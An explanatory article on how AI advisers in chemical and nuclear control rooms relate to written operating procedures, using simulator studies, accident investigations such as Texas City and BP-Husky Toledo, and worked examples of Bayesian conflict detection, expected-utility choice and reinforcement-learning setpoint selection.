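# AI decision support and written operating procedures in process control rooms

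## What do control-room operators do, and what are written procedures for?

A small crew runs a chemical plant, refinery or nuclear power station from a process control room. Most of the time, automatic controls keep the plant steady and the crew watches. When the controls cannot correct a problem, the operators step in and work from written procedures, which are approved documents, on paper or on screen, that set out the steps for a plant task or upset. If the operators fail or run out of time, automatic safety systems shut the equipment down.

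AI advisers are a newer source of guidance. They recommend a diagnosis or an action to the operator but do not act on the plant themselves. Researchers have built several and tested them in simulated control rooms. Whether their advice should supplement the written procedures or replace them depends a good deal on what the procedures are for.

### The room and the people in it

Researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere adapted a simulated formaldehyde plant for experiments on control-room support. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. A pump draws liquid methanol from a storage tank, and a heater vaporises it. The vapour mixes with compressed air and reacts to form formaldehyde, which water then absorbs.

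In normal operation, automatic controllers run all of this. A controller compares a measurement, such as the pressure in the tank, with its target value (the set point), and opens or closes a valve to correct the difference. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that chemical plants rely heavily on these controllers, which make the routine adjustments while the operator follows the instrument signals on a screen. The operator can also switch a controller to manual and choose the setting.

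The formaldehyde operator sits in front of three displays. The middle one shows the whole process as a flow diagram. The left one shows a "mimic", a live drawing of the plant section the operator has opened, with its valves and readings. The right one shows the alarm list, a graph of production and, in some versions of the experiment, the procedures and an adviser's suggestions.

An alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a preset limit. *Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* (Amazu, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from industry guidance, under which an alarm should signal a disturbance that requires the operator to act. Many real alarms don't meet this definition. The simulator has 80 alarms, and its designers deliberately included nuisance alarms, which are unrelated to the fault the operator is handling. Each alarm has a tag, such as PAL01 for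 "pressure alarm low" in the tank section. In most versions of the experiment, each alarm also has a priority colour (yellow for low, orange for medium, red for high), which helps an operator facing several alarms decide where to start. An alarm flood occurs when more alarms arrive in a short time than an operator can deal with.

Control-room operators cannot fix some faults from their screens. In one of the simulated upsets, the cooling-water control fails in the heat recovery section. The operator tries manual control, finds that it does not help, and calls the supervisor, who sends a field operator to work on the equipment in the plant. Meanwhile, the control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating during an alarm flood until the 18-minute test ends.

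An automatic trip backs up the crew by shutting equipment down when a measurement reaches a dangerous limit. It is one of several protection layers, safeguards that can each stop an upset from becoming an accident. In nuclear stations, the trip usually happens before operators begin the emergency procedures. In guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), after the protection systems act, operators verify that the automatic actions happened, diagnose the situation, select the appropriate procedure and bring the plant to a lasting safe state. A chemical-plant operator who answers an alarm, by contrast, is often trying to correct the upset before the trip operates.

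### Kinds of written procedure

Designers decide where people take over from the automatic controls. *Operating procedures*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says they should define that point clearly. It also says that, while still studying the plant's hazards, they should justify relying on a person instead of an automatic system.

Written procedures cover the tasks that operators, rather than automatic systems, carry out. Normal operating procedures cover start-up, steady running and shutdown. An alarm response procedure explains how to check a particular alarm, what to do about it and how to confirm the result. Abnormal operating procedures are for wider disturbances, such as the loss of a pump or a cooling supply, which may set off many alarms but which the crew can still correct with the ordinary controls. Emergency operating procedures are for disturbances that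 those controls cannot correct. In a nuclear plant, their purpose is to maintain the fundamental safety functions and prevent damage to the reactor core, according to the IAEA's *Development and Review of Plant Specific Emergency Operating Procedures* (2006). Nuclear operators also keep severe accident management guidelines, which the IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* lists separately, for accidents in which the core is already being damaged.

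Emergency procedures also differ in how a crew chooses the right one. With event-based procedures, the crew first identifies the accident, such as a broken coolant pipe or a leaking steam-generator tube, and then opens the document for that accident. This works well if the diagnosis is right, but at Three Mile Island in 1979 it was wrong. The crew cut back the emergency water supply to the reactor while a relief valve was stuck open, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the valve.

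The nuclear industry afterwards moved towards symptom-based procedures, which start from readings instead of causes. The crew checks a short list of vital conditions, such as whether the reactor has shut down and whether the core has enough cooling, and restores any that are out of bounds, whatever the cause. Operators can therefore act before they fully understand what has happened. But a response that suits every cause is seldom the quickest for the actual one. Many plants keep both kinds of procedure and use the symptom checks as a backup in case the diagnosis is wrong.

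### The low-pressure alarm

The formaldehyde plant's methanol tank involves the same choice on a small scale. As the pump draws methanol out of the tank, nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure drops. Air can then get in, which is dangerous above a flammable liquid, and the tank can eventually collapse inwards. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: safe, some impurity of air in the tank, air in the tank, shutdown, implosion.

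Two faults can start this. In the easier scenario, the pressure controller fails and no longer opens the nitrogen valve, but nitrogen is still available and the operator only has to set the flow manually. In the harder one, the main nitrogen supply fails, and no valve setting will help. The PAL01 alarm sounds in both. In *Analysing "Human-in-the-Loop" for Advances in Process Safety*, Amazu, Briwa and colleagues (2023) set the goal of keeping a low-pressure switch, PSL01, from operating in the seven minutes after the first alarm. For the controller failure, they also assumed that the low-flow alarm and the tank's safety valve were out of order, so PAL01 is the operator's cue to begin.

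Amazu, Demichela and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats*, reproduce the alarm response procedure for PAL01. It has three parts.

Steps 1 and 2 are troubleshooting. The operator compares the tank pressure with its normal value of 1 ata (one atmosphere, measured from vacuum), then the nitrogen flow with its normal value of 4 Nm³/h (cubic metres an hour, at standard conditions). If the flow is below 3.5 or above 4.5 Nm³/h, the operator continues with the procedure.

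Steps 3 and 4 are control tasks. The operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual and sets the flow between 5.2 and 5.5 Nm³/h, which is more than the tank normally needs.

The operator begins the evaluation at step 5 by watching the pressure for two minutes. If it starts to rise, the operator keeps watching until the alarm clears and then notifies the supervisors. If it does not, the operator skips to step 8 and switches to the backup nitrogen supply. If the pressure is then below 0.988 ata, the operator also turns the methanol pump down from its normal 0.85 kW, but not below 0.5 kW, so that liquid leaves the tank more slowly.

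The operator doesn't have to decide which of the two faults has occurred before following these steps. The two-minute watch distinguishes them, because a manual valve setting restores the pressure after a controller failure but not after a supply failure. This is the symptom-based approach, and it takes time. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the backup supply takes about two minutes to start. Watching the pressure and waiting for the backup therefore take more than half of the seven minutes in the harder scenario.

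The procedure also omits some causes of low pressure, such as a pump drawing methanol too fast. If the pressure is low but the nitrogen flow is normal, step 2 leads back to step 1, and the operator keeps repeating the same steps.

### What a procedure does besides listing steps

Those few numbers took a good deal of earlier work. Someone had to determine, while no alarm was sounding, how much nitrogen restores the pressure, how far the pump can slow down and how long to wait before giving up on the valve. In a real plant, much of this comes from hazard analysis, the systematic study of what could go wrong, and the procedure passes the results to the operator. *What are intelligent procedures and how can they be developed* (2016), a paper from a chemical engineers' safety conference, cites a British requirement that companies use the results of their reviews of safety-critical tasks in both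 their procedures and their management of staff competence.

A written procedure also preserves the analysis behind it after the people who did that analysis have left. The HSE lists protection against the loss of operating knowledge, for example when experienced staff leave, among the reasons hazardous industries need procedures. Other reasons include fewer errors, standard working practice, a basis for training, and legal duties. According to *Usable procedures*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines, new workers learn the task from the same tested information that keeps experienced workers consistent.

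A written procedure gives the crew a common plan. If the control-room operator reports being at step 8 of the PAL01 procedure, the supervisor knows at once that the manual valve setting did not work and that the plant is switching to backup nitrogen. A relief operator who arrives mid-upset can continue from the same step.

A written procedure also gives other people a standard for checking what an operator did. Amazu and colleagues used the procedure to score how accurately their participants had handled the controller failure: the further a participant's nitrogen setting was from the middle of the written range, the lower the accuracy. An accident investigator or a shift supervisor can do much the same with a plant's logs. Without an approved range, they would have to rely on opinions about what a sensible operator would have done.

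A procedure is not a strong safeguard by itself. HSE's *Human factors* guidance links problems with procedures to numerous incidents, identifies too much reliance on them as one of the main causes, and warns against using them as the only defence against human error.

### Four roles for AI

AI can enter this arrangement in four ways, and they differ in how much of the approved document the operator still works from.

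The most modest kind of support is finding the right procedure. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Experiment data* that the formaldehyde plant has a procedure for each of its 80 alarms. An operator using the on-screen version clicks on the plant section and then on the alarm tag, which is easy with one alarm but much harder when many go off at once. Hsieh and colleagues built a system in 2012 for the equivalent problem in nuclear plants. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, it uses a database of abnormal symptoms to help operators filter out irrelevant information and identify the right abnormal procedure. The operator then reads the approved text in full. If the system has picked the wrong procedure, the operator may well notice while following the troubleshooting steps, because the readings will not match.

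A second possibility is to cut the procedure down to the steps that apply. Kang and Lee's 2022 emergency guidance system monitors a nuclear plant and presents only the most relevant tasks. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 95 per cent reduction in tasks in tests of a framework of this kind. For PAL01, such a system could drop steps 1 and 2, since it already has the pressure and flow readings, and could skip the valve adjustment if it had established that the main supply had failed. Every step left on the screen would still be approved. But operators can't easily notice a missing step, so they are less likely to catch a wrong deletion than a wrong document.

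The formaldehyde experiment tested an adviser used alongside the written procedure. One of the four groups had the adviser, whose suggestions appeared in a box on the right-hand display, below the full procedure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe it as a supplement to the existing procedure, not a replacement. Its recommendations are shorter than the written steps and are derived from the current state of the plant instead of being extracted from those steps. In the controller-failure scenario, it recommends a nitrogen flow of 5.6 m³/h, just outside the written range of 5.2 to 5.5. A difference this small probably does no harm in this tank, but the operator still has to choose which to follow.

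Finally, the advice can replace the procedure, leaving the operator with no approved document to check the recommendation against. Abbas and colleagues discuss a possible future system that would go beyond advice and act on the plant itself, taking over the recovery and asking the operator for approval. Advice can also replace a procedure without anyone deciding that it should. The designers of one AI adviser meant it to supplement the procedures, and participants who had it were free to use either or both. Amazu and colleagues note that some of these participants did not use the on-screen procedures, because they had the AI.

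## When do written procedures fail operators?

The PAL01 procedure does not cover a pump that draws methanol too fast. Procedures in real plants fail in other ways. The crew may choose the wrong one or find the right one too late. The text may be out of date or too vague to act on. A procedure can also be generally sound but wrong for the plant's current state, and sometimes nobody has written one. An adviser could help much more with some of these failures than with others.

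### Choosing the wrong procedure

Operators have to match a document to what they see on their screens, and participants sometimes got this wrong even in the formaldehyde simulator. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes participants who misidentified an alarm's name and opened the wrong procedure. Some of those who had no priority colours couldn't tell which alarm mattered most. They worked through the wrong procedure, saw that it had not solved the problem, and went back to the right one.

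At Three Mile Island, the crew misdiagnosed the accident, and the written procedures did not help them correct the error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the relevant procedures very confusing and thought operators could read them in a way that led to the mistakes they made. A senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had noticed a problem in a very similar earlier accident, but the operators received no clear new instructions. The commission also blamed deficient training.

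The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published new guidelines in 1982. The NRC's *Review Procedures for the Evaluation of Procedures Generation Packages* says they were meant to help plants write emergency procedures for a broad range of accidents, including several equipment failures at once. The industry's move to symptom-based procedures had the same purpose. But *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new approach, warned that a crew that watches only a few vital conditions may not be able to tell similar-looking accidents apart.

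Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, put crews in that position in the training simulators at two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, including all the operating crews then on shift, and each crew had four or five members. Each plant ran its own version of two emergencies, for a total of 38 cases. The researchers videotaped the crews and searched the transcripts for actions not specified in any procedure step.

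In one emergency, reactor coolant leaks into the low-pressure system that removes heat after a shutdown. A relief valve on that system discharges into a tank inside the containment building. The tank bursts, and radiation alarms sound in containment. To the crew, this looks like a broken coolant pipe inside containment, and the emergency procedures led crews to the one for that fault. One of the plants had a procedure for the actual leak, but most of its crews could not reach it by following the steps, because they either never came to the step that led to it or came to that step when the readings did not meet its conditions. Most crews still identified the leak, using plant diagrams and alarm printouts.

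An AI adviser looks promising here. Before the crew study, the same research programme had run an early AI program, the Cognitive Environment Simulation, on both versions of the leak. Roth and colleagues report that it detected disturbances sooner than human crews and followed up their implications more thoroughly. However, the comparison used only one two-person crew of training instructors for each version, and the program did not have to work through the emergency procedures at the same time. An adviser that names a cause also has the same weakness as event-based procedures, so the crew would still need the symptom checks.

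### Finding the right one too late

Following a procedure and working out what is wrong take up the same operators' time. Some of the nuclear crews spent a long time on the step about finding the leak. Others split up, with one group looking for the leak while the other continued towards the cooldown procedure, which reduces the leak's effects. The six crews that split up reached that procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for the ten that did not. The size of this difference is uncertain because the crews chose their own way of working and only two split up in the harder version of the scenario, but crews that split up were faster on average in both versions.

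An AI adviser could take over some of the search for the leak and leave the crew free to follow the procedure, but it would need to know which step they had reached. In one crew that split up, the group looking for the leak shut off a cooling-water loop that the other group's steps relied on. The two groups caught the conflict because they were telling each other what they were doing.

The way a procedure is written can also slow people down. Some of the formaldehyde procedures referred participants to a second procedure, and participants found the extra searching distracting. Others gave no exact waiting time after a control action, which tempted participants to act again immediately. Amazu and colleagues noticed that some participants with the AI adviser turned to it only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedure. That is reasonable if the advice is right, but it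 means they used the adviser when they had the least time to check it.

### Outdated and vague text

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower. They fed liquid into it for three hours without taking any out. The tower overflowed, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The start-up procedure required operators to fill the tower until its level transmitter read 50 per cent, about 6.5 feet, and to leave the outlet valve on automatic control. In the fatal start-up, the operators filled it far higher and put the valve in manual, as most earlier crews had done. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reviewed the computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the fatal one, for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). In 15 of them the liquid rose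 above the range that the transmitter could measure, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Only one start-up kept both the level within that range and the pressure within its alarm limits.

The operators kept the level in the tower high because it swung sharply during start-ups and they knew that losing it altogether could wreck the furnace. They did not know how dangerous a high level was, and the procedure included no warning about it. Nor did it explain why the outlet valve mattered or include a step for comparing the flow in with the flow out. It also did not cover stopping a start-up halfway and handing it to another shift, as happened that day. The refinery had lowered the pressure at which the tower's relief valves opened, from 70 psi to about 40, without updating the procedure. Managers still certified it as current every year, and they let operators mark any step "not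 applicable" and proceed another way.

BP's own investigation put more weight on the operators, naming the failure of staff to follow procedures as a critical factor (EHS Today, *BP*, 2005). Following them would have mattered, since a tower filled to 6.5 feet with its outlet working would not have overflowed. But BP's finding does not explain why nobody corrected either the practice or the document after 18 earlier start-ups, most of them outside the written limits. Engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they were unaware of the deviations, although managers had access to the records.

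An adviser could have warned the operator that liquid was going in and none was coming out. That warning requires only subtracting one flow from the other, which doesn't need AI, but the control system showed the two flows on separate screens. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the level transmitter showed 7.9 feet when the liquid stood at 158 feet. An adviser that relied on this reading would have been as wrong as the operator was, and one trained on the previous start-ups might well have treated overfilling as normal. Software could also report that operators keep departing from a step in the outdated procedure, but somebody would still have to find out why and rewrite it.

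A procedure can be up to date and still too vague. In one version of the nuclear leak, crews reached a step that read "try and identify and isolate the leakage", with no further detail. Guidance was also vague in the second emergency in the study by Roth and colleagues. In that emergency, the plant loses the water supply to its steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve leaks although its indicator reads closed. At one plant, the only guidance on starting emergency water injection early was a caution that the crew could do so if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise that the choice was theirs, and the majority waited until conditions had worsened enough to meet a more explicit criterion.

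An adviser could forecast when the plant would reach that criterion, which would make "degraded" more specific. The decision whether to inject early is harder to hand over. Early injection makes up for the leak but may delay the recovery of normal cooling. The procedure leaves that trade-off to the crew, but an adviser's designers would have to settle it beforehand.

### When the steps don't fit the plant's state

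At the other plant, the crews restored water to the steam generators. The emergency procedures then required them to return to the reactor trip procedure they had been using. Some of its steps would have cut off the cooling again. The procedure writers knew that this could happen, and their background document left how to handle it to the operators' judgement.

Most crews saw the problem and did not follow those steps. However, two of the ten had trouble finding the leaking relief valve. They used the same kind of reasoning that led other crews to the right answer, but at first they wrongly attributed the falling pressure to the cooldown they had started themselves, so they decided against emergency injection.

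An adviser works from current readings, so it could check what a step would do before the operator carried it out. To do this well, it would have to separate the effects of the crew's own actions from those of a fault, as crews had to do in all four scenarios. Here the crews were feeding the steam generators by an unusual route and had little experience of what to expect. An adviser trained on normal operation would lack that experience too. One built on a physical model of the plant might do better if the model included that route.

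### No procedure at all

Early on 20 September 2022, a leak forced BP-Husky's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, to shut down one of its units. The crude oil distillation tower, which normally sent naphtha (a light, flammable liquid) to that unit, was unstable for the rest of the day. It lost its pumparounds, the loops that draw hot liquid from the tower, cool it and return it. The pressure rose high enough to open a relief valve at least 11 times, according to the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The refinery had no procedure for losing all the pumparound cooling, and no guidance on when to shut the tower down instead of trying to stabilize it. Managers and engineers met in the afternoon and decided that a shutdown was unnecessary.

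Operators had an emergency shutdown procedure for the first unit that involved diverting the tower's naphtha to storage, but it did not account for an upset that produced more naphtha than the storage route could take. A drum at the top of the tower began to overfill. At 5:41 p.m. a control-room operator opened a valve to relieve it, which sent naphtha into a gas plant that the refinery was bypassing that day. The naphtha overflowed from there into another drum that normally holds only fuel gas for the furnaces and boilers.

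The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10. The operator did not radio the outside operators until 6:17, and the console received 55 alarms in the meantime. A common industry threshold for an alarm flood is ten alarms in ten minutes. The console had been at or above that rate almost continuously since 7 a.m., and it recorded 3,712 alarms in 12 hours.

Nobody had written a procedure for a high liquid level in that drum. The refinery's general draining instructions did forbid draining anything to the ground, but two outside operators did so while trying to empty the drum quickly. The vapour caught fire at 6:46, killing them both.

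The refinery's alarm figures had given little warning, because most of its monthly averages in 2022 met the industry targets. One of those targets allows a console to be in flood for about one per cent of the time, or roughly seven hours a month, all of which could fall on one operator's shift. The refinery now analyses its alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and the CSB has closed its recommendation on the matter.

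At 6:10, the operator most needed to know where the liquid was coming from. An adviser that linked the rising level to the valve opened half an hour earlier could have recommended closing the valve, which the CSB concludes could have prevented the accident or made it less severe. The drum also had two level instruments of different types, whose readings diverge when the liquid is naphtha instead of the usual water-based solution. The refinery's new owner has since added an alarm for this divergence, which again needs no AI. The operator might have missed either message among all the other alarms. Even in the formaldehyde simulator, which had far fewer alarms, several participants did not immediately notice the adviser's suggestion.

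The refinery had never assessed the hazards of emptying a drum full of naphtha, so an AI adviser would have had no approved answer to draw on. It could have produced an answer of its own, but the operators could not have checked it in the time they had.

The new owner has written procedures for draining the drum and for losing the pumparounds. The CSB found that operators following the pumparound procedure would have shut the tower down or put it in a safe holding mode before noon. The owner wrote that procedure knowing what had happened, so it is bound to fit that day well. The owner also installed an automatic drain on the drum and a limit on how far the naphtha valve can open, which work even if operators have no time to read a procedure.

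### Two views of rules

Texas City seems to support making operators follow procedures, while the nuclear simulations seem to favour letting them use their judgment. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and finds two views that match this split. In the first, experts set comprehensive, fixed limits on what operators may do, and managers should suppress violations as bad behaviour. In the second, rules are local and changeable, operators are experts who help to make them, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to varying situations.

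The best argument for strict limits is that people who depart from a rule often don't know what it protects them from. The operators at Texas City were experienced and had a sensible aim, to protect the furnace, but they did not know the danger of a high level. They could not have learned it from earlier start-ups, because none had ended in disaster. Skill also varies from crew to crew, so a plant that relies on judgement depends on whichever crew is on shift. In each of the four nuclear scenarios, at least one crew had difficulty finding the source of the problem and acting on it.

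The best argument for letting crews adapt procedures is that no procedure writer can foresee every state of a plant, so a crew that always obeys will sometimes do harm. For example, the steps that would have cut off the reactor's cooling again came from some of the most carefully prepared procedures in any industry. The psychologist James Reason, whom the CSB cites, called departures that people have to make to get the job done "necessary violations". Roth and colleagues showed that crews trying to follow their procedures can still face situations that call for such departures, but they wrote their scenarios to be difficult, so their results don't show how often these situations arise.

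The two views conflict less if somebody reviews departures from the procedure. Hale and Borys propose a framework that draws on both views and makes monitoring and adapting the rules the central task. At Texas City, BP's management-of-change policy required a hazard review before anyone altered a start-up procedure. Managers let operators and supervisors keep changing steps without one, so nobody with a wider view of the hazards checked the changes.

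People who favour strict limits think an adviser should keep operators on the approved steps and warn them if they miss one, while those who favour adaptation think it should help operators judge whether those steps suit the situation. Roth and colleagues lean towards the second view. They saw potential value in aids designed to help crews explain what the plant is doing and plan a response, though the crews they studied still gave high priority to getting through the emergency procedures.

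## How does an adviser turn plant data into a recommendation?

An on-screen procedure can use live plant data without AI. *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) describes three types of computerised procedure from IEEE 1786, an engineering standard for the nuclear industry.

A Type 1 procedure shows the text on a screen with links for moving around it, similar to the formaldehyde plant's on-screen procedures. A Type 2 procedure also shows the live reading inside the step and checks whether the step's condition is met. At step 2 of PAL01, it might show a nitrogen flow of 3.1 Nm³/h and mark it as below the limit of 3.5. A Type 3 procedure adds controls, so the operator could switch the nitrogen valve to manual from within step 3, or have the system evaluate a predefined sequence of steps.

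These definitions come from a 2009 version of the standard. The current edition, IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Human Factors Applications* (2026), is a recommended practice, whereas earlier editions were guides.

Computerised procedures can fail in ways that paper procedures can't. Gertman and colleagues point out that the system may freeze halfway through a procedure, and that operators who can each see the procedure's status on their own screens may stop telling one another what they are doing. But the logic is simple, because even a Type 3 procedure tests only the conditions its writers included, so anyone can compare it with the approved text. An adviser also has to work out what is wrong and which action is best. The one in the formaldehyde experiment does this by detecting a problem, diagnosing it, choosing an action, setting an exact value and checking that value.

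### Detecting a problem

The adviser's model of the plant is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for a quantity or condition, such as the nitrogen flow, and each arrow shows that one node affects another. Each node has a table of probabilities. The table for tank pressure, for example, gives the chance of each pressure for every combination of gas mass and gas volume. The software can use these tables and the current readings to calculate probabilities for the nodes that have no reading.

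Mietkiewicz and colleagues built most of these tables from the physics of the process. They divided each quantity into intervals, because such networks work better with a limited number of values. For the pressure table, they took 25 sample values from each interval of gas mass and volume, calculated the pressure with the ideal gas law, and used the share of results in each pressure interval as its probability. Some nodes, such as the faults, have no equation, so they filled in those tables from logic or prior estimates, and they say the numbers need careful revision.

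To detect a problem, the adviser tests whether the readings fit together. The test comes from Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, who tried it on a medical diagnosis system. They reasoned that correct readings from a case the model covers should support one another, so they should occur together more often than they would by chance. If they occur together less often than that, something may be wrong. The conflict measure puts a number on this:

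conf(e) = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) ]

The numerator is the product of the observations' separate probabilities, and the denominator is the probability of seeing them all at once. When the numerator is larger, the logarithm of the ratio is positive and the adviser flags a conflict.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that "nitrogen valve commanded open" has a probability of 0.9 and "low pressure" has a probability of 0.05. If they were unrelated, they would occur together with a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. But an open valve should keep the pressure up, so the model gives the pair a probability of only 0.01. The measure is log(0.045 / 0.01), which is about 1.5 with natural logarithms, so the adviser flags a conflict. (Jensen and colleagues used base 2, which changes the size of the result but not its sign.)

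Unlike an ordinary alarm, which watches a single measurement, the conflict measure can detect readings that are each within limits but don't belong together. The result depends on the probabilities in the model. If the designers had given the pair a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the measure would not have flagged the same readings. Jensen and colleagues said more work was needed to understand how much a particular positive value means. The formaldehyde adviser treats any value above zero as a conflict.

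### Diagnosing the fault

The adviser then searches for a fault that would make the readings consistent. It adds a possible fault to the observations and recalculates the measure. If the result is negative, that fault explains the conflict.

Suppose a stuck valve has a prior probability of 0.01, and the probability of a stuck valve together with both observations is 0.008. The numerator becomes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00045, and log(0.00045 / 0.008) is about −2.9, so a stuck valve explains the conflict. The observations raise the probability of a stuck valve from 1 per cent to 80 per cent, which is 0.008 divided by the probability of both observations, 0.01.

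A fault can pass this test and still be improbable. With the same two observations, a fault whose probability rose from 0.1 to 1 per cent would bring the measure down to about −0.8, but the cause would almost certainly be something else. The test shows that the readings have made a fault much more probable than before, so an adviser also has to consider how probable it has become. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe a good explanation as one that is improbable before the observations and probable after them.

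In the formaldehyde tank, the model predicts a nitrogen flow of about 3.9 to 4 m³/h when automatic control is on and nothing is broken. A lower flow conflicts with this prediction, so the adviser assumes that the valve control has failed. A failure of the main nitrogen supply produces the same readings at first, so the adviser makes the same diagnosis. If the flow still doesn't match the set point when the adviser checks again ten seconds later, it changes the diagnosis to a failed main supply and recommends the backup.

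This second check serves the same purpose as the two-minute watch in the PAL01 procedure, but it uses the flow, which should respond sooner than the pressure. This could save nearly two of the seven minutes available. In a real plant, however, a slow valve could be mistaken for a failed supply.

The adviser can diagnose only faults that its designers put in the model. Jensen and colleagues call such a model a closed world, and they say that it cannot distinguish a case it doesn't cover from bad data. In one test, they asked the builder of the medical system for findings from a healthy patient and got a conflict measure of 23.3 because one value was wrong. They traced the conflict to one part of the network, and the builder realised that he had given them 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the measure fell to −1.5.

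A person found that mistake because the system reported only a conflict and its location. The formaldehyde adviser also names a fault. The tank faults that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe are failures of the valve control and the main supply. A broken flow meter that reads low would produce the same conflict as a real loss of flow, so the adviser would probably name the valve control first and then the supply.

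### Choosing an action

The designers extended the Bayesian network into an influence diagram so that the system could recommend an action. The diagram adds nodes for the operator's options and for how good or bad each outcome would be. In the tank model, the options include turning automatic control on or off, changing the nitrogen flow or the pump power, and using the main or backup supply.

The software compares options by their expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

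EU(a) = sum over h of U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here a is an action, h is a possible state of affairs, such as a particular fault, and e is the set of observations. U(a, h) is the value of taking action a when h is true, and P(h | e) is the probability of h given the observations. The adviser recommends the action with the highest total.

For example, suppose the pressure is low and the adviser puts the chance of a controller failure at 80 per cent and of a supply failure at 20 per cent. The operator can set the flow by hand or switch to the backup supply. The costs below are invented, and utility is the cost with a minus sign.

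| Action | Cost if the controller failed (80%) | Cost if the supply failed (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the flow by hand | $1,000 | $100,000 | $20,800 |
| Switch to backup | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Setting the flow by hand is the right response to the more probable fault, but switching to the backup has the lower expected cost because a wrong guess about the supply would cost $100,000. The recommendation depends on the costs as much as on the probabilities. If a wrong guess cost $40,000, setting the flow by hand would have an expected cost of $8,800 and would be the better choice. Someone has to decide on these figures before the adviser is installed, and they aren't shown to the operator with the recommendation.

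The formaldehyde adviser doesn't make full use of this weighing. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, it first selects the fault that resolves the conflict, enters that fault into the model and only then compares actions. In the example, it would use only the controller column and recommend setting the flow by hand. The ten-second check limits the harm because it soon shows that the valve isn't helping. Keeping both faults in the calculation would be safer in a plant where a wrong first action was harder to undo.

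The model treats a pressure between 101,200 and 102,600 pascals as safe and a pressure below 96,800 pascals as certain to destroy the tank. The designers suggest a cost of about $1 million for an explosion. Because each action changes the future pressure, the software recalculates the probability of each outcome for the tank under every option.

The adviser predicts pressure over the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so the adviser can warn the operator of trouble up to ten minutes away. The forecast assumes that the operator makes the right decision at every step, so it may be too optimistic if the operator is slow or busy with other alarms.

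The adviser then goes through each decision and leaves out any for which the best option is the default, so its advice is shorter than the written procedure. For the controller failure, it recommends turning off automatic control and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h. When it finds no fault, it recommends monitoring the plant.

The designers did not have time to build a model of this kind for the whole plant, so for the cooling-water upset they built a smaller one that covers only the parts the scenario needs. It guides the operator through manual control and the call to the supervisor, then advises on the reactor's cooling-water temperature. The designers list the difficulty of scaling up as a limitation. A plant with 80 alarms would need either many such models or a general one that gives vaguer advice.

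### Setting an exact value

An operator has to enter one number, so a recommendation of "between 4 and 7" is not much help. The recommendation is a range because the method divides quantities into intervals, and narrower intervals would make the tables too large to calculate in time. The designers therefore added a second kind of AI to pick a single value.

This part uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries actions in the plant simulator and receives a score, called the reward, after each one. Over many runs it learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The reward here is the distance of the measurements from their set points, with a minus sign:

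r = − ( |y₁ − s₁| + |y₂ − s₂| + … )

Each y is a measurement and each s is its set point, so the best possible reward is zero. If the flow is 0.5 below its set point and the pressure is 0.02 below, the reward is −0.52. Unless the designers rescale the measurements, the flow error counts 25 times as much as the pressure error here, although the pressure is what threatens the tank. The reward is also the same whether a reading is too high or too low by a given amount, and it includes none of the accident costs in the influence diagram.

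The agent has one neural network that proposes a setting and two that estimate the total future reward. Training uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single estimate tends to be too high. The agent takes the current and previous readings and the recent control actions as input, because one snapshot doesn't show how the plant's state is changing.

The adviser has several agents, each for a particular kind of upset, and it calls on one only after the influence diagram has detected that upset. One reason is that ordinary controllers already do well in normal operation. Another is a result from Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), who trained similar agents in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*. They used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements that researchers often use to test controllers. An agent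 trained on both normal and abnormal states for 250 runs never settled on a good strategy and did worse than the conventional controller. An agent trained only on abnormal states did well after 50 runs.

In a longer comparison, the best specialised agent had an average reward of −14,274, against −14,942 for the conventional controller. An agent that learned from everything, without a conventional controller beside it, scored −20,702. The agent therefore learned much better when it specialised, but the best specialised agent outperformed the conventional controller by less than 5 per cent.

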